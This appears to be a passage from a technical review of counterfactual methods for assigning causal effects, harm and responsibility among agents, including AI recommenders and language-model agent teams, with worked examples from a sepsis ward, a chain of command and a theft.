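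### Putting the outcomes in order

Triantafyllou and colleagues close the gap with an assumption they call noise monotonicity. The analyst orders the possible values of each variable and assumes that, for any fixed values of the variable's causes, higher noise never gives a value earlier in the order. Pearl had introduced the idea for variables with two values.

When the outcomes are ordered worse, same, better, a patient with low noise does badly on any treatment. After C, the patient is worse if the noise is at most 0.5. After E, the patient is worse if the noise is at most 0.2, the same if it is between 0.2 and 0.5, and better if it is above 0.5. A patient who was worse after C therefore has noise of at most 0.5 and would have had no chance of being better after E.

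With the outcomes ordered same, worse, better, the lowest 30% of the noise gives "same" after either treatment. These could be patients who react to neither. After C, noise between 0.3 and 0.8 gives "worse". After E, noise between 0.3 and 0.5 gives "worse" and noise above 0.5 gives "better". The recorded patient got worse after C, so the noise was between 0.3 and 0.8. Within that range, E gives "better" from 0.5 to 0.8, so the chance that the patient would have got better after E is 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6.

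Both orders reproduce the table exactly, and each has a possible medical explanation. Under one order, the clinician's response has no effect on this patient's death. Under the other, it raises the chance of death by 0.6 and the environment's part is −0.6, so the total is zero.

No record could show that the noise monotonicity assumption is false. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that, for any multi-agent Markov decision process and any choice of orders, there is a noise-monotonic model that fits. They use the earlier construction, with its stretches of noise laid out in the chosen order. In their follow-up paper, they say that noise monotonicity limits only the counterfactuals that a model can express, not the process or the policies. The assumption is therefore convenient, but support for it has to come from knowledge of the patients rather than the data.

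With only two possible values, the choice of order doesn't matter, because reversing it only means counting the noise from the top instead of the bottom. This settles the earlier disagreement about the less predictable visitor. Under the assumption, a visitor who would try a closed door would also go through an open one, so the effects for the night of the theft are −9.86 in total and −6.86 through the visitor. The rival equation, which gave −10 and −8, violates the assumption because it has visitors who try closed doors but walk past open ones.

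For two-valued variables, Pearl's monotonicity condition says that no individual responds in the opposite direction to the average. Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that noise monotonicity is strictly stronger, using an example with three noise values. However, the difference in that example seems to come from how the noise values are labelled. Swapping the second and third values makes the example noise-monotonic and leaves every counterfactual in it unchanged.

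### From overlaps to an estimate

Under noise monotonicity, each value of a variable corresponds to one unbroken stretch of noise for each setting of the variable's causes. The chance that the variable would take one value under one setting and another value under another is the length of the overlap between the two stretches. The identification lemma states this for any number of settings:

P(x₁ under setting 1, and …, and xₖ under setting k) = max(0, smallest P(X ≤ xᵢ given setting i) − largest P(X < xᵢ given setting i))

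The signs ≤ and < refer to the chosen order. The overlap is the smallest upper end of the stretches minus their largest lower end, and the maximum with 0 covers stretches that don't overlap. For "worse after C and better after E" with the order same, worse, better, the upper ends are 0.8 and 1 and the lower ends are 0.3 and 0.5, so the overlap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Dividing by 0.5, the chance of the recorded result, gives 0.6 again.

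Everything on the right-hand side comes from the data. Because the noise terms are independent, the analyst can compute the probability of any counterfactual scenario by multiplying overlaps of this kind, one for each state or action, and summing over the possible intermediate values. Agent-specific effects are therefore identifiable once the orders are given.

Earlier results of this type required a strong form of the assumption, in which different noise values always give different outcomes, so the noise can be recovered exactly from the record. That form suits continuous quantities such as blood pressure. On the ward, every noise value up to 0.5 can lead to "worse", so only the weaker form applies, and the record narrows the noise to a range of values.

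In practice, adding up every scenario takes too long, so Triantafyllou and colleagues sample:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities and the policies from the records, and choose an order for each variable.
2. Find the stretch of noise behind each recorded state and action, and draw a point from it at random.
3. With this noise, compute the alternative run and then the mixed run, and note the outcome of the mixed run.
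4. Repeat from step 2, average the outcomes and subtract the recorded one.

In the ward example, with the patient's possible states ordered same, worse, better, a draw of 0.41 means that the patient would also have been worse after E. The clinician keeps them in and they survive. A draw of 0.62 means that they would have been better, so in the mixed run the clinician sends home a patient who is worse. The patient dies in about 60 of 100 draws. With 100 draws, an estimate of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.05.

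Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that the estimates are unbiased if the model has the right probabilities and orders. The orders are much harder to get right, because more data improve only the probabilities.

### Six agents on a graph

To find out how much errors matter, Triantafyllou and colleagues used a simulation whose equations they wrote themselves. Six agents start at one point and cross a three-row grid in four steps, each going up, down or straight on at every step. They succeed if two agents finish in each row. Each agent sometimes acts at random, the first 5% of the time and the sixth 30%. Otherwise they go straight on unless their position is crowded, in which case they may move towards a row with fewer than two agents.

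From 500 failed runs, Triantafyllou and colleagues kept the 854 alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 0.75. For each action, they computed the agent-specific effect through all 31 groups that the five other agents can form. They then recomputed the effects with deliberate mistakes.

The first mistake was in the policies. The estimates remained good, especially for small effects, if the assumed rate of random actions was off by at most 5 percentage points. This is encouraging for analysts who have to estimate policies from logs, although only one number per agent was wrong and the rest of each policy was correct.

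The other mistake was in the order of the actions. The simulation used the order up, down, straight. Triantafyllou and colleagues report a relatively low error for the exact reverse and large errors for the other orders. The reverse has a low error because the identification lemma gives the same answer for an order and its reverse, and the remaining error presumably came from sampling. Three actions therefore have only three orders that the lemma distinguishes, and both of the wrong ones gave large errors.

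This test was lenient in one way, because some order was correct for every action in the simulation and the analyst's only mistake was to pick a different one. The behaviour of a real clinician or language model may not fit any order.

The sepsis trends with the clinician's trust in the AI held under five other versions of the assumed equations, each based on orders that Triantafyllou and colleagues drew at random. This is fairly good evidence for the trends but weak evidence for any one patient's figures, such as the 45.6% that ran through the agents after the change of treatment at step 10. The trends are averages over thousands of actions, and an order that raises one patient's effect may lower another's. One end of the trend was also certain in advance, since the effect through a clinician who always follows the AI is zero under any equations.

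Five sets is also a small number, since eight treatments alone can be arranged in 40,320 orders, or 20,160 if an order and its reverse count as one. Choosing a sensible order is easy for a number, such as the penalties in the grid game, but much harder for a patient with several vital signs, because someone has to decide whether low blood pressure with normal oxygen is worse than low oxygen with normal blood pressure.

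### A noise term for every outcome

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, need no order. They wanted to find particular cases in which a proposed policy would have done better or worse than the one in use. Their model gives each possible next state its own noise term, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution with a longer right tail, the Gumbel distribution. The process moves to the state with the highest score:

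score of a state = log(probability of the state) + noise of the state

Each state has the highest score with exactly its own probability. To compute a counterfactual, the analyst draws noise values that fit the record, replaces the probabilities with those under the alternative action, and finds which state now has the highest score. The same method works for agents' choices. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) specifies it for every state, observation and action in a model with several agents.

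For the patient who was worse after C, the Gumbel-max model gives a 40% chance of being worse after E, a 14% chance of being the same and a 46% chance of being better. The effect through the clinician is therefore 0.46, which lies between the values of 0 and 0.6 given by the two orders.

Oberst and Sontag justify the model by its counterfactual stability, which means that the outcome can differ from the recorded one only if the alternative action multiplies the new outcome's probability by a larger factor than the recorded outcome's. On the ward, compared with C, E multiplies the probability of "worse" by 0.4, of "same" by 1 and of "better" by 2.5. A patient who was better after C would therefore certainly have been better after E. A patient who was the same after C might have been better after E but could not have been worse.

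Stability is a reasonable requirement, but even when applied to every patient, it leaves our patient's chance of "better" anywhere from 0 to 0.6, and both orders above satisfy it. The exact figure of 0.46 comes from the Gumbel distribution, and there is no medical reason to choose that distribution. With two-valued variables, stability is enough to determine the answer, which is the same as under noise monotonicity, so either assumption gives the visitor's −9.86 and −6.86.

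The Gumbel-max model can also give odd results. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) gives the example of a process that could have moved to state 0, 1 or 2, with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and moved to 1. From a different starting state, the process moves to 0 with probability 0.4 and to 2 with probability 0.6. Given the recorded move to 1, the Gumbel-max model raises the probability that the process would have moved to 2 from this other state to 0.65, even though state 2 was possible in the record and did not happen.

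### Bounds instead of a single number

An analyst who doesn't want to commit to one model can report the range of values across all the models that fit the table. We can think of each patient as having a type, which specifies the condition they would have after each treatment. With two treatments and three conditions there are nine types, such as "worse after C, better after E". To find the range, a computer can search for the mixes of types that reproduce the table and make the probability of interest as high or as low as possible.

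The number of types grows very fast with the number of states and actions. In a process with 10 states and 4 actions, a type specifies the next state for each of the 40 state-action combinations, so there are 10⁴⁰ types. Lally and colleagues prove that for Markov decision processes the search reduces to short formulas, in which the limits for a transition depend only on its own probabilities and those of the recorded transition. In their experiments, the formulas were 4 to 251 times faster than the Gumbel-max model. They then look for the actions with the best worst-case result.

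Without further assumptions, the range is often a useless 0 to 1, as on the ward, and the uncertainty compounds over many steps. Lally and colleagues therefore assume stability and add a condition they call counterfactual monotonicity, under which observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the counterfactual, and not observing a possible outcome can't make it more likely.

On the ward, E leads to "better" half of the time, and "better" was possible after C but didn't happen, so its counterfactual chance is at most 0.5. Likewise, the chance of "same" is at most 0.3. The chance of "worse" is at most 0.4 according to the table, so the chance of "better" is at least 0.3.

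| Assumption | Chance of "better" after E, for a patient who was worse after C |
|---|---|
| None (the table alone) | 0 to 1 |
| Order worse, same, better | 0 |
| Order same, worse, better | 0.6 |
| Counterfactual stability | 0 to 0.6 |
| Gumbel-max model | 0.46 |
| Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 0.3 to 0.5 |

The narrowest range excludes both orders, which is a reason for caution. With the order worse, same, better, a bad result after C raises the probability of the middling result after E from 0.3 to 0.6. Counterfactual monotonicity rules out this increase, although one would expect it if the bad result was a sign of a frail patient. The condition seems better suited to outcomes with no natural ranking than to degrees of health.

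The 0.5 and the other probabilities are estimates. A follow-up paper, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026), allows each probability to lie anywhere in an interval. In its example, the best estimate of the probabilities implies that a sepsis patient would have had a good outcome with a different dose, but other probabilities that fit the data equally well may imply that the dose made no difference. The paper gives limits that hold for every set of probabilities in the intervals and every causal model that meets its conditions, and proves that the limits are as tight as possible in all but one case. On the ward, if the chance of "better" after E could be as high as 0.6, the upper limit for our patient rises from 0.5 to 0.6.

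Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest using bounds for their own decomposition and warn that the parts may then no longer add up to the total effect. Under both of Lally and colleagues' conditions, the effect on our patient's death through the clinician is between 0.3 and 0.5, and the effect through the environment is between −0.5 and −0.3. Adding these intervals gives −0.2 to 0.2, although the total effect is exactly zero.

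Multiple steps add another obstacle. The alternative run and the mixed run pass through different states with the same noise, so an agent-specific effect depends on what one noise value does in both runs and in the record. Limits on one counterfactual transition at a time don't cover that combination. The ward example avoids this problem only because the mixed run and the record are the same on Tuesday.

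### When the paths diverge

A recorded path is evidence about an alternative path only to the extent that the two have something in common. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) studies how much the recorded path affects the probabilities along the alternative one. If it has no influence, the counterfactual probabilities equal the ordinary ones, so the answer to "what would have happened to this patient?" is a forecast for patients in general.

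Suppose that on Wednesday the recorded patient could only have died or gone to intensive care, with equal chances, and died. After E, the same patient could only have stayed on the ward or gone home, also with equal chances. In the Gumbel-max model, the death gives no information about the noise of states that couldn't have followed, so the chance of going home is still 0.5. Under noise monotonicity with the order dead, intensive care, ward, home, the death implies low noise, so the chance of going home is 0. The table of probabilities alone is consistent with any value from 0 to 1. The noise-monotonic answer's apparent specificity to the patient comes entirely from the order here.

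*Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* suggests considering only alternative paths on which the recorded path still has some influence. Requiring influence at every step can leave very few paths to compare, and in one of the paper's examples only the recorded path and one other remain. A looser version requires influence at least once within a chosen number of steps.

Triantafyllou and colleagues avoid part of the problem in their sepsis experiments by ending the comparison at the round in which the recorded patient died, after which the log has no data. An effect on the outcome is therefore only an effect on whether the patient is alive at that round, and the patient might still have died soon afterwards.

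### Actions made of words

The Gumbel-max model can be applied to language models, which write by sampling one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a list of probabilities. An analyst with access to the probabilities could infer noise for each recorded token and reuse it after changing an earlier message. However, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* that token-level counterfactuals are often inadequate for agents, because an agent's actions are implicit in its text and the range of possible actions is open-ended.

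In Shah's refund example, the support agent could word a refusal in many ways. Keeping the noise behind the seventh token of the recorded reply may preserve a phrase without showing whether the agent would have refused. Pona and colleagues instead reason about high-level features of an action that matter to the user. They tested the approach on text-based games and generated text, intervening on tokens and on the model's internal representations.

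An analyst could, for example, sort replies into "refuses", "asks for more information" and "refunds". The agent then has three actions, which have a plausible order, instead of an endless number of possible replies. But the analyst has to justify the categories as well as the assumptions about noise. Two replies in the same category may lead the next agent to act differently, and then the effect through that agent depends on how the analyst defined the categories.

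### Causes that nobody recorded

Everything above assumes that the noise terms are independent of one another. This assumption fails if an unrecorded factor affects both an agent's choice and what happens next.

Suppose half of the ward's patients are frail, and clinicians can see this but the chart doesn't record it. The clinicians give C to 80% of the frail patients and 20% of the others. Whichever treatment they get, 60% of the frail patients and 10% of the others get worse. In the records, 50% of patients get worse after C and 20% after E, as in the table, although the choice of treatment makes no difference to who gets worse. A trial that assigned treatments at random would find 35% getting worse after either. An experiment would therefore correct the averages here, unlike in the recanting witness case.

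A correct average is not always enough when agents act on what they can see. *Learning in Causal Markov Games* (Maiti and Bareinboim, 2026) extends the multi-agent model so that hidden factors can affect an agent's action, the rewards and the next state. In its example, the police repeatedly question two friends separately, and each can stay silent or betray the other. The consequences depend on hidden circumstances such as the strength of the evidence. Both friends always judge these circumstances correctly in one version and always misjudge them in another.

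An experimenter who dictates the friends' actions gets the same results in both versions, so can't tell them apart. But if the friends follow their own judgement, their average payoff is 0 in one version and −2.4 in the other. Always betraying gives −1.9 in both. Maiti and Bareinboim prove that almost any ordinary multi-agent model is compatible with two such versions, and that the payoffs can be arbitrarily far apart. This matters for agent-specific effects because working out the alternative run requires knowing what the agents would do of their own accord and how their choices are related to the circumstances.

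One remedy is to record what each agent was inclined to do as well as what it did. One of Maiti and Bareinboim's learning algorithms does this and treats the inclinations as part of the state. Its guarantee then requires more data, by a factor equal to the square of the number of joint actions. For two agents with eight actions each, that is 64², or 4,096. Maiti and Bareinboim also give an algorithm for two agents who can't see each other's inclinations, but they guarantee only that it eventually reaches an equilibrium.

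Maiti and Bareinboim still assume that the hidden factors behind different agents' choices are independent, and Triantafyllou and colleagues leave hidden common causes to future work. If the guard and the visitor had both heard the same rumour about the valuables, an analyst could easily mistake the visitor's decision for a response to the guard's.

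## What the split says about harm that another agent carried out

The calculations so far trace the effect of one agent's action forward to a loss. An investigator starts from the loss and wants to know what part each agent played, including agents who did not carry out the harm themselves. In the earlier chain of command, where a relay passes a manager's harmful order to an operator, withholding the order had an agent-specific effect of −1 through the operator and 0 through the relay.

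### The relay's zero

The relay played a part in the harm, and a more careful relay could have made a difference, because the operator would have done nothing if the relay had kept the order to itself. An investigator could easily conclude the opposite from the 0.

Every agent that only sends messages gets a score of 0, whatever the messages contain. The analyst knows this before looking at the record, so the score is not evidence about what this relay did.

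Suppose the manager only asked for a storeroom to be locked, but the relay told the operator to empty it, and the operator threw the goods away. The manager's message again has a total effect of −1, all of it through the operator. The relay gets 0, the same as when it passed the message on faithfully.

A 0 can also mean that an agent didn't react. Both kinds of 0 occurred in the grid game, where the planner responded to the changed pickup and the other actor did not. Publishing only the scores hides this difference.

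The simplest remedy is a separate calculation that starts from the relay's own decision to pass the order on. Totals calculated this way can't serve as shares of the harm, though, because in the chain of command the manager, the relay and the operator would each get −1 for a single loss of 1.

An analyst who wants to give the relay a share can apply the Shapley value to path-specific effects, though Triantafyllou and colleagues don't propose this. Those effects were 0 through either agent alone and −1 through both, so the relay and the operator get −0.5 each. This treats the chain more sensibly, but it relies on the first view's odd combinations, such as a relay that passes on an order nobody gave.

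### A backup who steps in

Now suppose that a backup operator watches the first operator and does the job if the first doesn't. If both act, the backup does no further damage. On the recorded day, the manager gives the order, the first operator acts and the backup stands by. Without the order, the first operator would have done nothing and the backup would have acted. The loss would still have been 1, so withholding the order has a total effect of 0.

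The agent-specific effects keep the order in place and change only the operators' behaviour:

| Who behaves as though there were no order | First operator | Backup | Loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First operator | Does nothing | Stands by | 0 | −1 |
| Backup | Acts | Acts | 1 | 0 |
| Both | Does nothing | Acts | 1 | 0 |

The first operator's Shapley share is ½ × (−1) + ½ × (0 − 0) = −0.5. The backup's is ½ × 0 + ½ × (0 + 1) = +0.5. The shares add up to the total agent-specific effect of 0, and the environment's part is also 0.

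The −1 shows that the first operator acted because of the manager's order and that this act produced the loss. An investigator who looked only at the total could miss the manager's influence. The zero total is still correct, and it matters to someone deciding whether a ban on such orders would have helped. But it is less certain than the −1 because it depends on what the backup would have done, and the log shows only that the backup stood by. The −1 uses that recorded inaction, so it needs no model of the backup. The record of that day can't support a manager's argument that somebody else would have done it anyway.

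The Shapley shares are harder to interpret than the −1. The backup gets +0.5 for a day on which it did nothing. The first operator's share also depends on the number of backups. With nine, any of which would step in if the first operator didn't act, that share falls from −0.5 to −0.1, although the events of the day are the same. An organisation could therefore shrink the share of whoever does the damage by adding idle backups.

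### Which actions caused the loss?

Definitions of actual causation also deal with backups and hold some facts fixed. They are used to decide whether a particular action caused a particular outcome, which is a yes-or-no question, so they don't give an amount. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, compares three of these definitions in a model where agents act over time and see only part of the state.

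The but-for test from law is used to find a smallest set of actions without which the outcome would not have occurred. In the backup case, no single action meets this condition. The first operator's act meets it only together with the backup's inaction, because preventing the outcome requires both that the first operator refrain and that the backup not step in. Under this test, the backup's standing by therefore counts as part of the cause.

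The latest version of Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of causation allows the analyst to hold other actions at their recorded values while applying the test. With the backup held at standing by, the loss disappears if the first operator refrains, the relay keeps silent or the manager withholds the order. All three are therefore causes, including the relay, whose agent-specific effect is 0.

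Holding recorded actions fixed can give the wrong answer when an agent chose its action in response to the one being examined. In an example from Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, a bodyguard can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine, and an assassin sees which and poisons the other. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. If the poison is held fixed in the wine, putting the antidote there would have saved the victim, so the Halpern–Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause of the death. But the assassin would then have poisoned the water instead, so the bodyguard could not have prevented the death.

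Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic propose a new definition that starts from a but-for set and sorts its actions by what each agent knew. An action counts as a cause if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined scenario, and otherwise as a contingency, a background condition that the analyst fixes. For the chain with a backup, this again makes the order, the relaying and the first operator's act three separate causes. The backup's inaction is a contingency, since the backup would have seen the first operator do nothing. In the poisoning, changing the assassin's act alone saves the victim, so the smallest but-for set doesn't include the bodyguard's act.

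The split gives a worse answer here. Moving the antidote has a total effect of 0 on the death. The mixed run leaves the antidote in the water and has the assassin poison the water, so the victim lives. The agent-specific effect through the assassin is therefore −1, and the environment's part is +1. The manager's order had the same −1 through the first operator and the same total of 0, yet few people would say the bodyguard and the manager are related to the harm in the same way. The −1 means the victim would have lived if the assassin had been misled about the antidote. That could help someone plan better protection, but it doesn't justify blaming the bodyguard.

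### How responsible is each agent?

Hana Chockler and Halpern introduced a common way to turn a list of causes into degrees of responsibility. If an agent contributed m actions to a cause, and the cause and its contingency together contain k actions, the agent's degree of responsibility is m/k. An agent who appears in several causes gets the highest ratio. In the backup case, the manager, the relay and the first operator each get 1/2, because each contributed one action to a cause that requires holding one other action fixed. With no backup, each would get 1, so idle backups dilute this measure too.

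Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic deal with one version of this problem. If an assassin poisons a glass at the first opportunity and would have done so at the second had the glass still been clean, the Chockler–Halpern degree is 1/2. It would be 1 if the assassin had planned only one attempt, so a more determined assassin gets a lower score. Their methods leave the agent's planned repeat attempts out of k, so the degree is 1 in both cases. A second attempt planned by an accomplice still counts in k.

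They compared the definitions on a version of the card game Goofspiel, in which two teams of two players bid cards for prizes. For each deck size from four to eight cards, they analysed 50 games that one team failed to win. With six cards each, that team's two players make 12 choices in a game. In at least half of those games, the Halpern–Pearl definition counted two or more choices as causes that the new definition treats as contingencies, and the but-for test counted three or more. Correcting these and the other errors they identified changed the players' degrees of responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the method. These are the largest changes in any game, so they don't show the size of a typical error.

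Even with the definition settled, the division of responsibility depends on how the causes are counted. One five-card game ended in a 0–0 draw, and 19 combinations of cause, alternative action and contingency would have turned it into a win. As Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic used more of this information, most of the responsibility moved from one player to the other. They found the causes by exhaustive search, but the number of combinations grows quickly, so *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023) instead uses a tree search guided by random sampling.

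### Harm compared with a default action

Causing an outcome is not the same as harming someone. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm by comparing how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had taken a chosen default action:

harm = E[max(0, utility under the default action − utility as recorded), given the record]

Taking the maximum with 0 keeps harm separate from benefit, which has its own formula. In their example, a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%, but the first never kills anyone who would have lived untreated. The second does so in 10% of cases, because half of the patients it kills would have recovered without it. Like the effects for a recorded case, the 10% depends on the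 causal model, since the survival rates alone are consistent with any figure from 0 to 20% for either treatment.

If utility is minus the loss and the default is closing the door, the caretaker's harm to the owner is 10. Richens and colleagues add path-specific harm in an appendix, using the first view's method of switching arrows off. In the door case, the direct harm with the visitor's action frozen is 9, and the harm through the visitor is 8. These are the first view's effects with the sign reversed.

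Richens and colleagues use path-specific harm for cases in which somebody else would have done the damage. In one example, Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but Eve would have stolen them a moment later if Alice hadn't, so the total harm is 0. Alice's direct harm is calculated by blocking the effect of her action on Eve's. Eve then doesn't steal the clubs even if Alice leaves them alone, so Alice's direct harm is the loss of the clubs. The same method covers harm that someone else repairs. If Alice takes money from Bob's account and Eve gives him the same amount out of pity, the total harm is 0, but the direct harm is the amount Alice took.

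This works for the first operator in the chain of command, whose direct harm is 1 despite the backup. It works less well for the manager. If every arrow into the other agents' choices is switched off, the relay passes on an order that nobody gave, the operator acts, and the manager's direct harm is 0. To get 1, the analyst has to switch off only the arrow from the first operator to the backup. Direct harm therefore doesn't capture harm that an agent does through other agents, and the analyst has to say which responses count. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest defining an agent-specific version of counterfactual harm but don't work it out. It would presumably give 1 for the manager, through the first operator, and still 0 for the relay.

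Two further cases show that the causal model alone doesn't determine which paths to count. In one, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which stops Eve from stealing $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't stop her, shoots him to spare him the pain. Richens and colleagues show that the two cases have the same causal model, with a total harm of 0 and a direct harm of 1. They choose direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting because this matches people's intuitions, and they conclude that "did Alice harm Bob" has no single answer. That seems right, but it means that the formula can't settle a dispute about which kind of harm to measure.

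### Harm compared with a default outcome

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) uses actual causation instead. An action harms someone if it causes an outcome whose utility is below a default. The causal claim is contrastive, meaning that one action rather than another caused one outcome rather than a better one. As in the Halpern–Pearl definition of actual causation, the analyst may hold other facts at their recorded values.

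This handles backups without any choice of paths. In one of their examples, a military drone mistakenly bombs a refugee camp where a rebel group was about to kill everyone. The refugees would have died anyway, but the drone still counts as harming them, as intuition suggests, because its action caused their deaths when the rebels' inaction is held fixed. By the same reasoning, in the chain with a backup, the manager, the relay and the first operator all harm the owner.

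The objection to this definition is that it counts too much as harm. Richens and colleagues give the example of a soldier drowning in a river while his officer stands on the bank. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will fire if he doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the second sharpshooter shoots the soldier. If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter didn't fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer harmed the soldier on this definition. But the soldier would have died whatever the officer did, because a rescue would have drawn the first sharpshooter's fire.

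Agent-specific effects agree with Richens and colleagues here. The total effect of attempting a rescue is 0. In every mixed run the officer stays on the bank, so the soldier drowns even if neither sharpshooter fires, and all the agent-specific effects are 0. A path-specific effect that frees only the sharpshooter who fired gives −1, because it combines the rescue with the other sharpshooter not firing, as recorded. Agent-specific effects reproduce the counterintuitive answer for the bodyguard but not for the officer, because they vary only how the other agents behave, and the officer's inaction alone was enough to let the soldier drown.

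### The caretaker and the passer-by

A neighbour walking past on the evening of the theft sees the open door and leaves it open. If the neighbour had closed it, the visitor would have walked on. The neighbour's failure to close the door has the same total effect as the caretaker's, and that effect splits the same way. Most people would still judge the two differently, because closing the door was the caretaker's job.

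Richens and colleagues represent this difference through the default action. The caretaker's default is closing the door, so the harm is 10. The neighbour's default is walking on, which is what the neighbour did, so the harm is 0. They describe such a neighbour as failing to benefit the owner. The default also determines whether a clinician who withholds a treatment harms the patient. Giving the treatment is the natural default if guidelines require it, while the default for a bystander with no duty of care is doing nothing.

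A default utility is defined for the person harmed, so it is the same whether the caretaker or the neighbour left the door open. For the visitor's theft to count as harm, the default has to be better than being robbed. But then leaving the door open also caused a worse outcome than the default. Richens and colleagues make this point with a variation on the golf clubs example, in which Alice doesn't lend Bob a club, which she had no duty to do, and Eve robs him because he isn't holding one. They read the definition of Beckers and colleagues as implying that Alice harmed Bob.

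Beckers and colleagues see disagreement about the default as a strength, because it makes explicit what people are arguing about. In one of their examples, a patient dies after an AI system misses a tumour that a human would probably have found. The family compares this outcome with what would have happened under a human diagnosis. The hospital says that using the system was the best policy overall, and that only outcomes possible under this policy should count.

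Neither paper derives the default from the causal model. For harm that another agent carried out, the default is very important because it determines which of the many people who could have prevented the harm had a duty to do so. An effect split doesn't contain this information. It measures change in either direction relative to the recorded action, without regard to duty.

### A clinician with 73.5% of the blame

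Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest combining their split with a judgement about foreseeability. Their example is the failed sepsis treatment, in which giving vasopressors at step 10 instead of following the AI's advice to ventilate would have had an 82% chance of success. They reason that a clinician may be expected to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how the AI will respond to the change, especially if the clinician is new to its current version. The clinician would then bear 73.5% of the blame instead of all of it.

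The figure comes from leaving out the AI's share:

| Part of the total effect | Share | Counted as foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's state | 54.4% | Yes |
| Clinician's own later decisions | 19.1% | Yes |
| AI's later recommendations | 26.5% | No |

Discounting effects that an agent could not have foreseen is reasonable, and Triantafyllou and colleagues use it to illustrate how their method could support existing methods of assigning blame. But the percentage depends on several premises that don't come from the split.

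The 82% uses hindsight, because the analyst inferred the patient's noise from the recorded trajectory, including what happened after step 10, so it doesn't show that the clinician could foresee the whole effect on the patient. At step 10, the clinician could at best have known the ordinary probabilities for such a patient. If vasopressors usually help only slightly more than ventilation, following the recommendation was a reasonable decision that turned out badly. The average effect, given what the clinician knew at the time, would be a better measure of what they should have predicted.

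Counting the clinician's later decisions as foreseeable is also doubtful, because someone who can't predict the AI's recommendations can't fully predict their own responses to them. Leaving out those decisions as well would reduce the blame to 54.4%. But a clinician who had worked with the system for a year might foresee about half of its influence, which would raise the figure from 73.5% to about 87%.

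The analyst changed the agents first, and the shares also depend on that order. Under the same rule, a caretaker who should have expected rain but not a thief gets 20% of the blame in this order and 90% in the other.

The calculation also leaves out the AI's recommendation at step 10 because it came before the action that the analyst changed, even though the clinician's mistake was to follow that recommendation. The 26.5% measures how the AI would have responded afterwards, and excusing the clinician from that blame does not shift it to anyone else. To assess the recommendation, an analyst would have to change it and repeat the calculation, as with the relay.

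For the manager in the chain of command, the rule depends entirely on foreseeability. The manager only sends messages, so its effect has no environment's part, and it bears all of the blame if the operator's obedience was foreseeable and none if it wasn't. Obedience seems clearly foreseeable, since people give orders expecting others to carry them out, but that conclusion comes from the purpose of orders and not from the split. If a backup is in place, the rule gives no answer, because the total effect is 0 and a percentage of 0 is undefined.

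### Rerunning a team that includes a language model

Engineers can run some of these comparisons on real systems. A small example is the grid game with its language-model planner, for which Triantafyllou and colleagues averaged the results over five random seeds.

This design separates the action's effect through the agents' responses from its effect through the environment, whereas an ordinary rerun gives only the total. This is possible because the grid's rules determine the outcome of any combination of moves and objects.

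The game is weak evidence about teams in which language models talk to one another. The team has only one language model, Llama 2, which came out in 2023, and its fixed menu of eight instructions leaves little room for misunderstanding. The planner gets information about what the boxes contain and who has picked up what from a separate component, which Triantafyllou and colleagues assume to be perfect, so no agent in the game garbles an order while passing it on.

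Methods for finding faults in the logs of language-model teams don't make this separation, and in the chain of command they can point to different agents. Under Zhang and colleagues' test, the "decisive error" is the manager's order, with or without the backup, because the test also corrects what the backup would do. Shah's replay method, which looks for the last step where a redraw matters, picks the operator's step if the operator sometimes refuses orders. If the relay and the operator always obey, redrawing their steps changes nothing, and the method picks the manager's step. If there is also a backup, redrawing the manager's step changes nothing either, because the loss occurs with or without an order. The method then finds no step that mattered, although the first operator did the damage on the manager's order.
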